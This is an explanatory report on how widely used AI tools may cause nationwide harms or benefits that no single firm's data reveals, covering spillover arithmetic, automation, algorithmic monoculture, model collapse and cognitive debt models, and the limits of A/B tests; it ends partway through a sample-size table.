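# Societal-Scale Externalities of Widely Used AI Tools: Why Harms No Single Firm Can See May Appear Nationally

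## What a societal-scale externality is

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the decision that caused it. The textbook case is a factory whose smoke harms the neighbours. A societal-scale externality affects so many people that it can shift the average for a whole population, such as how much people in a country earn or how far they trust what they read. AI tools such as chatbots could have effects this large because a few companies design them and more than a billion people use them. A company can test a change to its chatbot, find that users like it, and still have no way of knowing how the change affects everyone else.

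### Private cost and social cost

A driver joins a crowded road for a trip that takes 30 minutes. Leaving fuel aside, those 30 minutes are the private cost of the trip. The extra car also slows the traffic behind it. If it delays 600 other drivers by one second each, they lose ten minutes in total, and those ten minutes are the externality. The social cost is the private cost plus whatever other people bear, which comes to 40 minutes. The driver does not bear the extra ten minutes and probably does not know about them. Someone who values the trip at 35 minutes will therefore make it, and the people on the road, taken together, will be five minutes worse off.

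The British economist Arthur Pigou built a theory of economic policy on this gap. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), he observed that industrialists care about the private net product of their operations, roughly what the owner gains, and not about the social net product, what everybody gains. Owners put money where the private return is highest, so when the two returns differ, too much goes into activities that harm bystanders and too little into activities that help them. Pigou never used the word "externality" (Faivre and Cen, 2026, *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*), but economists still use his examples of industrial smoke as a cost and the spread of knowledge as a benefit.

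Forty years later Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, noted that economists had largely followed Pigou's treatment. Coase doubted that such harm always calls for a tax or a ban, since a factory owner and a few neighbours may be able to strike a bargain. Such a bargain is hard to imagine when hundreds of millions of people are affected and most of them do not know it.

### Harm to users, and losses that come through prices

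Economists call a cost an internality when people impose it on themselves but overlook it when deciding what to do. The standard example is a smoker who gives little thought to lung disease thirty years away. A student who lets a chatbot write every essay, and so never learns to write, also bears an internality, while classmates whose unaided essays now look poor by comparison bear an externality.

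Writers on AI often use "externality" for both harm to third parties and harm to users themselves. Faivre and Cen define externalities as uncompensated costs on third parties, yet their list of AI externalities includes the time that users spend checking a chatbot's false statements and the privacy that users give up when developers train on their conversations. Some of the harm in both cases reaches third parties, such as people who later read the false statement or whose personal details were in the training data without their consent, but the rest falls on the user. A VoxEU article by the economist Daron Acemoglu helps clarify the distinction. When an online platform acquires data about one person, it also gains information about that person's friends and others in the same narrow demographic group, which Acemoglu calls a data externality. If the platform uses its information about a customer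 to manipulate that customer, however, the harm falls on the customer. Acemoglu (2021), in *Harms of AI*, added that no conclusive evidence at the time showed such costs to be imminent or substantial.

Internalities still matter to a country because enough of them will lower a national average, but they call for a different kind of study from externalities. Comparing users with non-users can reveal an internality, since only users bear it, but can miss an externality completely.

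Losses that reach people only through a change in prices, which economists call pecuniary externalities, also need separate treatment. When a second bakery opens on a street and bread gets cheaper, the first baker earns less on each loaf and customers save the same amount, but nobody has wasted any flour or labour. Similarly, if a chatbot pushes the going rate for translating a page from $30 to $20, the translator loses $10 and the client saves $10. That may be very hard on the translator, and a government may have good reason to care who gains and who loses, but it need not be a waste for society in the way that smoke is.

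Arguments about job losses are mostly about where this line falls. Faivre and Cen hold that replacing workers with AI is not in itself an externality, but that it can have wider effects because displaced workers spend less, need more public support and stop paying payroll tax. They cite a model by Falk and Tsoukalas in which firms ignore the consumer demand that their own layoffs destroy. Falk and Tsoukalas use this finding to argue for a Pigouvian tax on automation, which would be set to match the cost that falls on others.

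Electricity is a mixed case. Faivre and Cen report that AEP Ohio, a utility, told households to expect a $27 increase in their bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. To the extent that bills rise because more buyers compete for the same power, power producers gain what households lose. But utilities also build capacity for data centres that may use less than they forecast, which wastes resources if the capacity stands idle. Regulators may let the utilities recover the cost of this capacity from other customers, including households. Ohio's regulator responded with a tariff that makes large data centres pay for at least 85% of the capacity they contract for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years.

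### Two kinds of firm

In this subject, "firm level" can refer to either developers or adopters. A developer is a company that builds an AI product and decides how it behaves. An adopter is a firm or person that uses a developer's product. When an economist reports that AI raised productivity at the firm level, the firm is usually an adopter, such as a bank that put a chatbot on its help desk, but when a critic complains that a firm made its chatbot too agreeable, the firm is the developer.

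A chatbot's developer and a bank that buys it keep different records. The developer has conversations, ratings and cancelled subscriptions, and it can run A/B tests, which randomly give two groups of users different versions of the product. It does not learn how many people the bank laid off or how they fared afterwards. The bank knows its own wage bill and its customers' complaints, but not what will happen once every other bank has bought the same chatbot.

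A single decision by a developer can reach hundreds of millions of people in the same afternoon, whereas harm from adopters builds up from many thousands of separate decisions that each matter little. This makes it hard to say who should answer for an effect. Faivre and Cen encounter this problem with generative AI and artists: a tax on the companies that deploy these tools would miss those who scraped the artists' work for training, while a tax on those who collect training data might miss the companies that profit most from it.

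### The equation

A single equation captures most of the difficulty. Let Y be how one person fares on some outcome, say satisfaction with life on a scale from 0 to 100. Then

Y = a + b × (own use) + c × (share of others who use)

Own use is 1 for a user and 0 for a non-user, and the share of others who use the product runs from 0 to 1. A person's score is a in a country where nobody has the product. The individual effect, b, is how much a person's own use changes their score when everyone else's use is held fixed. The last term is the spillover, which is how much other people's use changes that person's score. The spillover equals c at full adoption, so the total effect of going from no use to full use is b + c.

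Suppose that a = 50, b = +2 and c = −5. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic holds for any others.

| Share who use | A user's score | A non-user's score | Gap | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 52 | 50 | +2 | 50 |
| 10% | 51.5 | 49.5 | +2 | 49.7 |
| 40% | 50 | 48 | +2 | 48.8 |
| 50% | 49.5 | 47.5 | +2 | 48.5 |
| Almost all | 47 | 45 | +2 | 47 |

A researcher who compares users with non-users finds +2 in every row. The spillover lowers both groups by the same amount, so it cancels out in the comparison. A larger sample would make the +2 estimate more precise but would not reveal the spillover. Meanwhile, the overall average falls by 3 points as adoption rises to 100%.

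The comparison is a correct answer to a narrower question. The two questions differ in their counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the product. The counterfactual for the gap of +2 is one person giving up the product while the country's other users keep it, whereas for the total effect of −3 it is a country without the product.

Users in this example are better off than they would be in a country without the product until adoption reaches 40%, where they break even. Non-users are worse off from the start. Yet no one ever has a reason to quit, because a person who gives up the product at full adoption drops from 47 to 45. The same logic applied in the driver example. In a country of 100 million people, each new user gains 2 points and lowers every other person's score by 0.00000005. Those losses add up to 5 points across the country, so each new user causes a net loss of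 3 points.

In practice, the effects b and c will differ from person to person, and b may shrink as others adopt the product, if part of the benefit was being ahead of them. The share of users that affects a person may be the share in their school or trade, not in the country. People also choose whether to use a product, so comparing users with non-users mixes the individual effect with differences that already existed between them. Random assignment removes that last problem, but it doesn't reveal c if the two groups live among the same people. To learn about c, researchers have to compare groups or places where different shares of people use the product.

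### How a harm escapes notice

A harm can be small for each person but affect a great many people. Suppose a new version of a chatbot lowers users' well-being by 0.01 standard deviations (SD), where the SD measures how widely people differ on an outcome. A developer that surveys 10,000 users of each version has about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.04 SD, so it would probably miss a drop of 0.01 SD. But if the same drop affected all 250 million adults in a country, scores followed a bell curve, and 5% of adults had been badly off, that share would rise to about 5.1%, or roughly 250,000 more people. This harm need not be an externality, since it could fall entirely on the users themselves. A company with a billion users could also run a test large enough to detect it, if it measured well-being and thought an effect of 0.01 SD was worth acting on.

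Larger tests do not help when the harm falls on people outside the firm's data. The household with the higher electricity bill and the person whose medical history a friend typed into a chatbot may never have used one. The developer has no account, rating or complaint from either of them, so it could measure the product's effects on users perfectly and still miss them. In the table they are the non-users, who lose up to 5 points and gain nothing.

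Other harms arise only when many people adopt a tool. One job applicant who uses a chatbot to polish a cover letter may stand out, but if all applicants do so, careful ones can no longer use their letters to show employers that they took care. In the worked example, a trial that covered 1% of the country would leave its participants 1.95 points better off and everyone else 0.05 points worse off, which would look like a success. If the harm began only at a threshold, say 30% adoption, the trial would find no harm to others because none would have occurred yet. A company can therefore test a product honestly before launch and still have no evidence about what will happen once many people use it.

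Firms can miss benefits in the same ways, so a firm's inability to see an effect is no reason to assume that the effect is bad. If c is +5, comparing users with non-users still gives +2, but full adoption now raises the average by 7. If b is −1 and c is +3, the same comparison makes the product look harmful, although the country gains 2 points from having it. Similarly, a programmer who uses AI to repair free software may help thousands of companies that rely on it, while the AI developer's records contain only an ordinary session.

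### How many people use AI tools

By late 2026 the share of people who use AI was large enough for spillovers to matter, if they exist. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), dated 29 September, reports 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 900 million in late February, according to CTV News. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports a 28 October statement by Alphabet, Google's parent, that its Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. The two figures can't be added together because one is weekly and the other monthly, and many people use both products.

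For the equation, the share of a population that uses a tool matters more than the number of users. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center between 17 and 23 February. About half used chatbots, about a quarter did so daily, and 44% used ChatGPT. Among employed adults, 38% used chatbots for tasks at work. Guskin and Schreier (2026), in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, put the share of chatbot users at 49%, compared with 33% in 2024. Pew changed its question in between, so the size of that rise is less certain than the two figures suggest.

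Even the distinction between users and non-users is unclear. Six in ten adults told Pew that they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, more than use chatbots, and another tenth were not sure whether they had. Use also varies widely by age. Among adults under 50, 57% used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of those 50 and over, and about three-quarters of people 65 and over never used a chatbot. A young office worker therefore has far more users around them than a pensioner does, and any study that compares American users with non-users is partly comparing the young with the old.

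## Models of how individually sensible choices add up to harm

Under the equation for individual and total effects, a product can help each user and still lower a country's average. Possible reasons for this can be found in formal models, in which a modeller states what each person or firm wants, knows and pays for, then works out what happens when they all act at once. The simplest model relevant to AI comes from medicine, and it applies even if nobody's choices affect anyone else.

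### Small shifts across a population

The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, distinguished the question of why one person falls ill and another does not from the question of why an illness is common in one population and rare in another. In one of Rose's examples, blood pressure varied about as much, proportionally, among middle-aged London civil servants as among Kenyan nomads of the same age group, but the whole London distribution was higher. High blood pressure was therefore common in London and absent among the nomads. A researcher could explain every difference in blood pressure among the Londoners and still miss what had raised it across the whole group.

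Small shifts of this kind have large effects at the extremes. Suppose that scores on an anxiety questionnaire follow a bell curve, that higher scores are worse, and that doctors treat anyone more than 2 SD above the average. About 2.28% of people are over that line. If something raises everyone's score by 0.1 SD, the line is only 1.9 SD above the new average, and 2.87% of people are over it. In a country with 250 million adults, the number of severe cases grows by 26%, from about 5.7 million to 7.2 million. The typical person moves only from the 50th percentile of the old distribution to the 54th, which nobody would notice.

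Using data from Framingham, a long-running American heart study, Rose similarly calculated that lowering everyone's blood pressure by 10 mm Hg would correspond to a fall of about 30% in deaths attributable to blood pressure. *Public mental health from an international perspective*, a German review, reports that Rose later found a close correlation between a population's average alcohol consumption and its share of problem drinkers. A difference of only 15 ml a week in average consumption was associated with a considerable difference in problem drinking. This correlation between populations is consistent with the argument but doesn't prove that changing average consumption would change the share of problem drinkers.

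The calculation assumes that everyone shifts by the same amount, so the curve keeps its shape. If the average rises by 0.1 SD but the spread narrows by 5%, the line is still 2 SD above the average in the new distribution, and there are no extra cases. There are also no extra cases if the whole shift happens among calm people who stay below the line. If a random tenth of the population moves by 1 SD and everyone else stays the same, the average still rises by 0.1 SD, but 3.63% of people end up over the line. That is 3.4 million extra cases instead of 1.5 million. These cases all look the same in a study that reports only the change in the average.

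If everyone shifts by the same 0.1 SD, the 1.5 million new cases are all people who were just under the line. Crossing it matters a good deal if it means losing a job, and much less if it only changes a label.

Rose also argued that a cause of disease is hard to detect when everyone is exposed to it. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, studies comparing sick people with healthy ones would lead researchers to conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease, because smoking could not explain why one person got it and another did not. Rose found a real case in Scotland, where the water is soft everywhere and its softness had no visible relation to deaths from heart disease. The relation was strong across the whole United Kingdom, where water varies much more.

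Even when exposure varies, a powerful cause can look weak. Michael Marmot's 2001 commentary on Rose, *Economic and social determinants of disease*, reports that among British civil servants in one study, age, smoking and job grade together explained only 7% of the variation between individuals in deaths from lung cancer, since most smokers never die of it. Yet 95% of the lung cancer deaths were among smokers. Both difficulties apply to AI as its use spreads. A study cannot compare exposed people with unexposed ones if hardly anyone is unexposed.

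Most cases of a disease may also come from people at low risk, because there are so many of them. In the data Rose used, mothers under 30 had a risk of only 0.7 in 1,000 of having a baby with Down's syndrome, but they had 78% of all babies and 51% of those with the condition. Mothers aged 40 and over, whose individual risk was far higher, had 13% of the affected babies. *How many future dementia cases would be missed by a high‐risk screening* reports similar results for dementia in its own cohort and cites a study of four risk scores in which 84% to 91% of cases arose among people rated as normal. If a harm is spread in this way, a developer that protects only its most vulnerable users could leave most of it in place.

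Individual choice will not fix such a problem, because a measure that greatly benefits a population offers little to each person who takes part. Rose called this the prevention paradox. Someone who finds a chatbot useful has no strong reason to give it up to avoid a 0.1 SD increase in anxiety. The paradox also applies to supposed remedies. In a World Health Organization trial of clofibrate, a cholesterol-lowering drug, the drug seems to have killed more people than it saved, although fatal complications affected only about one patient in 1,000 each year. Rose warned that risks this low may be hard or impossible to detect, even when they determine whether a mass programme does more good than harm.

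### Costs shared with rivals

Rose's argument doesn't depend on spillover, but the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) is almost entirely about it. A firm that replaces workers with AI keeps all the savings, but those workers were also customers, and most of the sales lost when they spend less would have gone to other firms.

In a simple example, ten identical firms share a market equally. A task costs a firm 1 in wages if a worker does it and 0.3 if AI does, so automating it saves 0.7. The worker who loses the task recovers 30% of the lost pay from a new job or benefits, so their income falls by 0.7. Workers spend half of any income on what these firms sell, so each automated task reduces the firms' combined sales by 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The firm that automated the task loses a tenth of that, 0.035, and its nine rivals lose the other 0.315.

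Firms automate the easiest tasks first, so each further task is harder to hand over. Let α be the share of tasks a firm has automated, and let the cost of integrating the next one be kα, with k = 1. The firm keeps going until this cost uses up its private gain:

0.7 − 0.035 − α = 0, so α = 66.5%

If the ten firms decided together, they would count the whole loss of sales:

0.7 − 0.35 − α = 0, so α = 35%

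In general, if automating a task saves s and reduces demand by ℓ, each of N firms automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks, whereas (s − ℓ)/k would be best for them jointly. A monopolist bears the entire loss and so chooses the joint optimum. More competition makes the problem worse, as the share automated rises from 52.5% with two firms towards 70% as the number of firms grows.

When all firms automate the same share α of their tasks, each firm's profit changes by 0.35α − α²/2 per task, whether or not the task is automated. The gain is about 0.061 at 35% and only 0.012 at 66.5%. The table shows one firm's gain, compared with a market without automation, when it matches its rivals and when it does not.

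| | Rivals automate 35% | Rivals automate 66.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Firm automates 35% | 0.061 | −0.038 |
| Firm automates 66.5% | 0.111 | 0.012 |

A firm earns more by automating 66.5%, whatever its rivals do. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The firms in the model are not short-sighted, and each could calculate the figures in this table. A promise to automate only 35% would not help, because any firm could raise its gain from 0.061 to 0.111 by breaking it.

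An automation level of 35% is best for the owners, but it reduces workers' total income, including what they recover, by about 25%. At 66.5%, that income falls by 47%. Under Falk and Tsoukalas's formula, a planner who gave at least a third of the weight to workers' income and the rest to profits would allow no automation. That is an odd result for a technology that does the same work for less money, and it reflects what the model leaves out.

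The model's measure of welfare includes only wages and profits, so it leaves out what buyers gain from lower prices. In the basic version, a firm produces the same amount whether people or AI do the work, and its revenue is its share of whatever customers spend. When spending falls, the same goods sell at lower prices. Some of the loss in the model is therefore a pecuniary externality, like the one between the two bakers. Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that the model understates consumers' gains when AI raises output.

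The economist Brian Albrecht made this point in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, responding to an earlier, looser account in which AI layoffs and falling spending feed each other with no natural limit. He argued that prices limit the spiral, because when supply rises, prices fall and people buy more. This objection works well against an endless spiral but less well against Falk and Tsoukalas's model, which settles at a definite level of automation. It does cast doubt on their measure of how much is lost at that level.

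#### Where the lost spending goes

The result also depends on how much of their profits owners spend on the ten firms' goods. In the basic model they spend none. If they spent half, each firm would recover more of what it now loses, and would automate 63.6% of tasks instead of 66.5%. If they spent 90%, it would automate 51.6%. The joint optimum stays at 35% in every case, so the gap narrows but doesn't close. Giving workers all the profits has the same effect as owners spending half of them, because workers spend half of what they receive in this market.

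Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a model with one sector understates the problem, because layoffs in one industry also reduce sales in others. But money that leaves one industry can reach another. Owners may buy holidays or pay for new data centres, which provides wages for the people who supply them. In a closed economy, the total loss of demand is the income that nobody spends or invests.

Whether that happens depends partly on governments and central banks. In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, Fornaro and Wolf (2026) modelled a whole economy in which workers spend all their income and owners, who are richer, save much of theirs. AI lets firms use machines for more tasks, which moves income from workers to owners and so reduces spending. As in Falk and Tsoukalas's model, no firm takes account of the sales other firms lose when it automates. If policymakers do nothing, the economy can fall into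 a slump with high unemployment, even though it could produce more than before.

If the central bank instead sets interest rates to keep everyone employed, the same advance in AI leads to a boom. Firms invest heavily at first, and in time workers consume more too, because total output grows by more than their share of it shrinks. Early on, though, the bank must accept higher prices, because real wages have to fall for firms to keep hiring and employers rarely cut pay in money terms. Later, weak spending by workers may call for interest rates below zero, which the bank cannot set. Fornaro and Wolf therefore suggest subsidising employment or cutting taxes on labour, and they stress that they do not predict a slump. Their model simplifies by assuming, for example, that workers have no savings and that people foresee the future perfectly. Still, it implies that if policy keeps total spending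 up, one firm's layoffs take much less from its rivals, and the figure of 0.35 that the example depends on is too high.

#### What displaced workers earn next

The example assumed that displaced workers recover 30% of their lost pay. Changing only that number gives the following results.

| Lost pay that workers recover | Share each firm automates | Share best for all firms |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 66.5% | 35% |
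| 80% | 69% | 60% |
| 100% | 70% | 70% |
| 120% | 71% | 80% |

If displaced workers recover 100% of their lost income, the externality disappears. Above 100%, its sign changes: displaced workers earn and spend more than before, but each firm captures only a tenth of the extra sales, so firms automate too little. Falk and Tsoukalas consider this case unlikely to apply soon, since studies of past layoffs found large, lasting earnings losses. Those studies cover only people who lost their jobs, while demand depends on the income of all workers, including those who fill any new jobs, and the two incomes can change differently. The employment data discussed later in the report bear on which row of this table is most accurate.

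#### Which remedies work in the model

Falk and Tsoukalas consider several other objections to their model. If layoffs push wages down, AI saves firms less and they automate less, but the gap remains because each firm still bears only a fraction of the demand loss it causes. New firms entering the market do not close the gap and may widen it. AI that produces more per task than a worker widens it because each firm then also automates to take customers from its rivals, though these gains cancel out when all firms do the same.

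A basic income paid to everyone raises a firm's sales by the same amount however many workers it lays off, so it does not change the firm's choice. A tax on profits does not change it either, because it takes the same proportion from every option. If five of the ten firms agreed to limit automation, they would each automate 52.5% of their tasks, while the other five would still automate 66.5%. A tax of 0.315 on each automated task, equal to the sales that rivals lose, does work, because each firm then stops at 35%. However, the tax office would need to know how many tasks each firm had automated, and firms might move the work abroad.

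In one version of the abstract, only such a tax can correct the problem. In another, quoted in Unpopular Front's *marx keynes and ai*, a political essay about the paper, a tax can correct it, and the setting is "a transitioning economy". The weaker claim fits the analysis better because Falk and Tsoukalas compare how policies affect this one externality and hold everything else in the economy fixed. The essay argues that a tax is too mild for the problem described and that society should coordinate investment instead.

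### Correlated decisions

Firms can also harm one another by making the same mistakes. In *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied firms that rank job applicants using either their own human reviewers or a shared algorithm. They proved that the shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of the people hired, even if it is more accurate than any one firm's reviewer. This can happen under ordinary conditions, without the algorithm breaking down.

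For example, suppose two firms each want to hire one of three candidates, one of whom is much stronger than the others. A coin toss decides which firm chooses first. A human reviewer recognises the strong candidate 70% of the time and otherwise ranks that person last. The firms' reviewers err independently. The algorithm recognises the strong candidate 85% of the time, but if both firms use it, they get the same ranking. The table gives one firm's chance of hiring the strong candidate.

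| | Rival uses its own reviewer | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own reviewer | 45.5% | 40.3% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 55.3% | 42.5% |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns, so both firms adopt it. Their combined chance of hiring the strong candidate is 85%. If both had kept their own reviewers, it would have been 91%, because the second reviewer often notices a candidate the first one missed. By switching, each firm improves its own judgement but removes a second opinion that had been helping the other firm.

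The candidate may lose more than the firms do. If ten firms are hiring, with enough candidates for all of them, and each uses an independent reviewer, the chance that every firm overlooks the strong candidate is about 6 in a million. If they all use the same algorithm, the chance is 15%, and applying to more firms that use the algorithm doesn't lower that chance.

But in the ten-firm case, if nine firms use the algorithm, the tenth can return to its own reviewer and hire good candidates the others have rejected. Its chance of getting the strong candidate rises from 8.5% to about 16%. Uniformity should therefore break down, unless the algorithm is also much cheaper than a reviewer or firms don't realise that they share its mistakes. So the harm depends on the algorithm's accuracy, but it also requires overlapping errors and something that keeps firms from profiting by being different.

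The same reasoning can apply outside hiring. If many writers take suggestions from the same chatbot, each text may improve while the texts become more alike, and readers lose variety that no single writer was responsible for providing.

### AI output that degrades later AI

Chatbots learn from text, and they now produce much of the new text available. A model trained on the output of earlier models can produce less varied and less accurate text, which researchers call model collapse. Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, asked what happens if people decide whether to use AI without considering this effect.

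In their model, people work in pairs on a joint product, such as a report. Each person can do their share by hand, leave it to AI or do nothing. A share done by hand adds b to the value of the product, which the two partners split equally. Working by hand takes more effort than using AI. A share done by AI also adds b when nobody else uses AI, but its value falls linearly as use spreads, to b − m when everyone uses it. Over time, people copy those who are doing better.

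Let b = 4.5, the cost of working by hand 2, the cost of using AI 1.5, and m = 2, which are values that Baumann and colleagues use for one of their illustrations. Without AI, everyone works by hand and ends up with 4.5 − 2 = 2.5. The first person to switch saves 0.5 of effort at no loss of quality and gets 3. If x is the share of people who use AI, the average person gets

2.5 + 0.5x − 2x²

Here 0.5x is the effort people save, and 2x² is the quality lost as more people use a tool that is also getting worse. The average rises until an eighth of people use AI, then falls back to 2.5 when a quarter do. People keep switching because each of them saves 0.5 of effort and bears only half of the quality lost through their own use. They stop when half the population uses AI, at which point the average is 2.25 and everyone is worse off than before AI existed.

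Baumann and colleagues proved that the result is always a loss if people would have done the work without AI and end up divided between using AI and working by hand. Those who still work by hand put in the same effort and contribute as much as before, but their partners contribute less on average, so they are worse off. AI users can't be doing any better, or those working by hand would switch to AI.

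The results differ for other tasks. The next table uses Baumann and colleagues' illustrative values, with b = 3.5 for work people would not bother to do by hand.

| Would people do it without AI? | Does quality fall much with use? | Example | Average without AI | Average with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Little (m = 0.4) | Transcribing recordings | 0 | 1.6 |
| No | A lot (m = 2) | Documenting software | 0 | 0.375 |
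| Yes | Little (m = 0.4) | Help with medical diagnosis | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Yes | A lot (m = 2) | Journalism, poetry | 2.5 | 2.25 |

AI helps in three of these four rows, although the third would also be a loss if m were above 0.5. The paper's abstract warns that, without intervention, sensible individual choices will "assuredly and profoundly" reduce welfare, which is a stronger claim than this table supports. The case for pessimism rests partly on habit, because if people who use AI for transcription then also use it for journalism they would otherwise have done by hand, its usefulness for transcription makes matters worse in journalism.

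The equations also imply that, among tasks of the last kind, the loss is smaller when quality falls faster, because people abandon a tool that is obviously failing. With m = 4 instead of 2, only a quarter of people end up using AI, and the average falls by 0.125 instead of 0.25. The loss is greatest when quality falls slowly enough for everyone to keep using the tool.

All of this assumes that AI work is never better than human work and that the quality of AI work automatically falls as use grows. But a developer might filter AI text out of its training data, pay people to write new material or improve the model in some other way. It has a reason to do so, since it loses customers if its product gets worse. If these measures keep m small, the result changes from a loss to a gain.

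### Cognitive debt

People's skills may decline whether or not the quality of AI does. Meng's preliminary paper *Cognitive Debt* (2026) compares relying on AI with borrowing money. Each person in the model has a stock of cognitive capital, meaning the ability to reason and check things unaided, and a stock of cognitive debt, meaning work produced with AI that the person could not reproduce or correct. Handing over more reasoning to AI raises output now but leaves less practice, so the capital shrinks and the debt grows. The debt doesn't affect output on ordinary days, but it reduces output when AI fails or when a task is beyond AI's abilities.

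People in the model judge the risk of such a failure from how often they have seen one. If they start with an estimate of 10% a year and lower it by a tenth after each year without a failure, their estimate falls to about 3.5% after ten years. Meanwhile, they rely more on AI, which raises the true risk. Meng borrows this idea from the economist Hyman Minsky, who argued that long periods of financial calm encourage the borrowing that leads to the next crisis. After a failure, people under pressure to keep up their output may use even more AI to repair the damage.

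A person's own loss of skill is an internality if that person overlooks it. Meng adds three ways that heavy users harm others. They make a general failure more likely, because people who rely on the same few AI systems make the same errors at the same time. They leave society with fewer people who can catch mistakes. They also raise the standard of output that everyone else must meet, which pushes others to rely on AI too. Meng proposes a tax on AI use that rises with the ratio of debt to capital in the whole population.

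Much of the decline follows from the model's assumptions. Meng assumes that cognitive debt grows faster than cognitive capital fades, and that at high levels of AI use, ordinary practice cannot make up the difference. In the model, AI quality has a fixed ceiling and falls as people rely on it, so there is no technical progress. Using AI as a tutor or checker creates no debt if it makes the user do the reasoning. The paper's introduction attributes the false sense of safety to rational updating of beliefs, but Meng later notes that people who understood how the risk arises would not necessarily be reassured by a quiet decade. The model therefore describes what would happen to a population that mostly uses AI to avoid thinking and learns about danger only from past failures.

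### From possibility to size

Researchers can use a model to prove that an outcome is possible, identify the conditions it requires, and decide where to look for it. If Falk and Tsoukalas are right, profits should fall during mass layoffs, whereas standard theory predicts that cheaper production raises them. The effect should be strongest in industries with many small competitors, not among dominant technology companies. They suggest looking first at customer support, software services and the back offices of banks. They accept that too few workers have been displaced so far for the effect to be visible, and describe their result as a structural vulnerability, not a diagnosis of a current crisis.

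The size of each harm depends on numbers that the models take as given. In the layoff model, the sign of the externality depends on whether workers as a group recover more or less than all of their lost pay. In the hiring example, the combined chance of finding the strong candidate rises from 85% to almost 98% if the algorithm makes its mistakes independently at each firm. For work that people would do anyway, the break-even point in the model-collapse example is m = 0.5, at which AI output loses about 11% of its value when everyone uses it. A company that tested the tool on its first few users would measure a gain of 0.5 for each user whether m was 0.4 or 2.

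## What companies learn from their own tests and usage records

The models don't establish how large each harm is, and the companies that build AI products are an obvious source of evidence. Developers constantly run experiments on their users, and they can study what those users write. The largest companies have so many users that they can detect differences too small for any university study to find. But they run their tests to choose between versions of a product, which is a narrower task than measuring the product's effects on a country.

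### How a test decides a launch

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company chose new versions of ChatGPT in spring 2025. Engineers tried many small changes to the model's training, tested each separately and combined those that helped into a single candidate. They scored the candidate on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding and conversation. Experienced staff chatted with it and judged whether its manner seemed right, and safety teams checked for serious harms, mostly ones that a malicious user might cause. If the candidate passed, a small group of users received it while others kept the old version. The company then compared the two groups' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers, and how they used the product. If the results looked good, the company released the new version to everyone.

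In an A/B test, a company randomly gives each user one of two versions of a product and compares the two groups. Because the assignment is random, the groups start out alike, and a large enough difference between them must come from the new version. If 62% of ratings are positive among a million users of the new version and 60% among a million users of the old one, the company can be confident that people prefer the new version, at least when they rate it. A/B tests are common throughout the technology industry. Collis notes in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that platforms such as Facebook run thousands of them every day.

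### What an A/B test can miss

Specialists know the limits of these tests well. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), of Google's search-advertising group, wrote in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that it is hard to find a number that captures whether a product works well. They added that tests usually end before users' habits change, and that an experiment on users cannot measure effects on other parties, such as advertisers. Another problem arises when users in the two groups being compared affect each other.

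In a test, a company can compare only what it records, and it rarely records how users' lives are going. The recorded numbers can also mislead, since a lonely person who talks to a chatbot for three hours looks like a satisfied customer. A developer could add a survey about well-being, but the people who answer may differ from those who don't. OpenAI's list of measures did not include such a survey.

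Many effects also take longer to appear than a test lasts. A student who relies on a chatbot loses practice over a school year, but a typical test ends within days. The product changes in the meantime. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, in the year after its launch in May 2024, so any one version would have been replaced before a year-long test of it ended. Some platforms deal with this by keeping a holdout group, a random set of users who receive none of the changes under test. Comparing them with everyone else gives the combined effect of many changes over months or years. Collis and coauthors used Facebook's holdout group to study the long-term effects of ads on users.

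An A/B test also assumes that one person's version does not affect another person's result. Statisticians call it interference when it does. Suppose that 2,000 people ask an AI assistant to book a restaurant table on Saturday night, and the town has 1,000 tables. Half the people have a new, faster version, which finds tables for 600 of its 1,000 users, while the old version finds them for 400. The test shows the success rate rising from 40% to 60%. Once everyone has the faster version, 1,000 of the 2,000 get a table, the same as before the test, because the extra bookings during the test took tables that the control group would otherwise have booked. In the equation for individual and total effects, b is +20 percentage points and c is −20.

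Interference can also hide an effect. If a new version makes people kinder to their friends, and some of those friends are in the control group, both groups benefit and the difference between them shrinks. Researchers can avoid this by varying adoption across whole towns or schools, but an ordinary A/B test assigns versions person by person.

People who don't use the product, such as someone whose medical history a friend types into a chatbot, are in neither group. A holdout group doesn't help, because it also consists of users.

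### How many users a test needs

For outcomes that a company does record, the number of users determines how small an effect it can detect. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of announcing an effect that does not exist, and they want 80% statistical power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting one that does. To detect an effect of d standard deviations, each group then needs about

n = 15.7 / d²

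people. The formula follows from how much averages vary by chance. With n people in each group, the typical chance error in the difference between the two averages is √(2/n) SD. The true effect has to be about 2.8 times that error, where 1.96 keeps false alarms down to 5% and a further 0.84 gives the 80% power. Setting d = 2.8 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives 2 × 2.8²/d², or about 15.7/d².

| Size of effect | People needed in each group |
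|---|---|
| 0.1 SD | 1,600 |
| 0.034 SD | 13,600 |
| 0.01 SD | 157,000 |
| 0.001 SD | 15.7 million |

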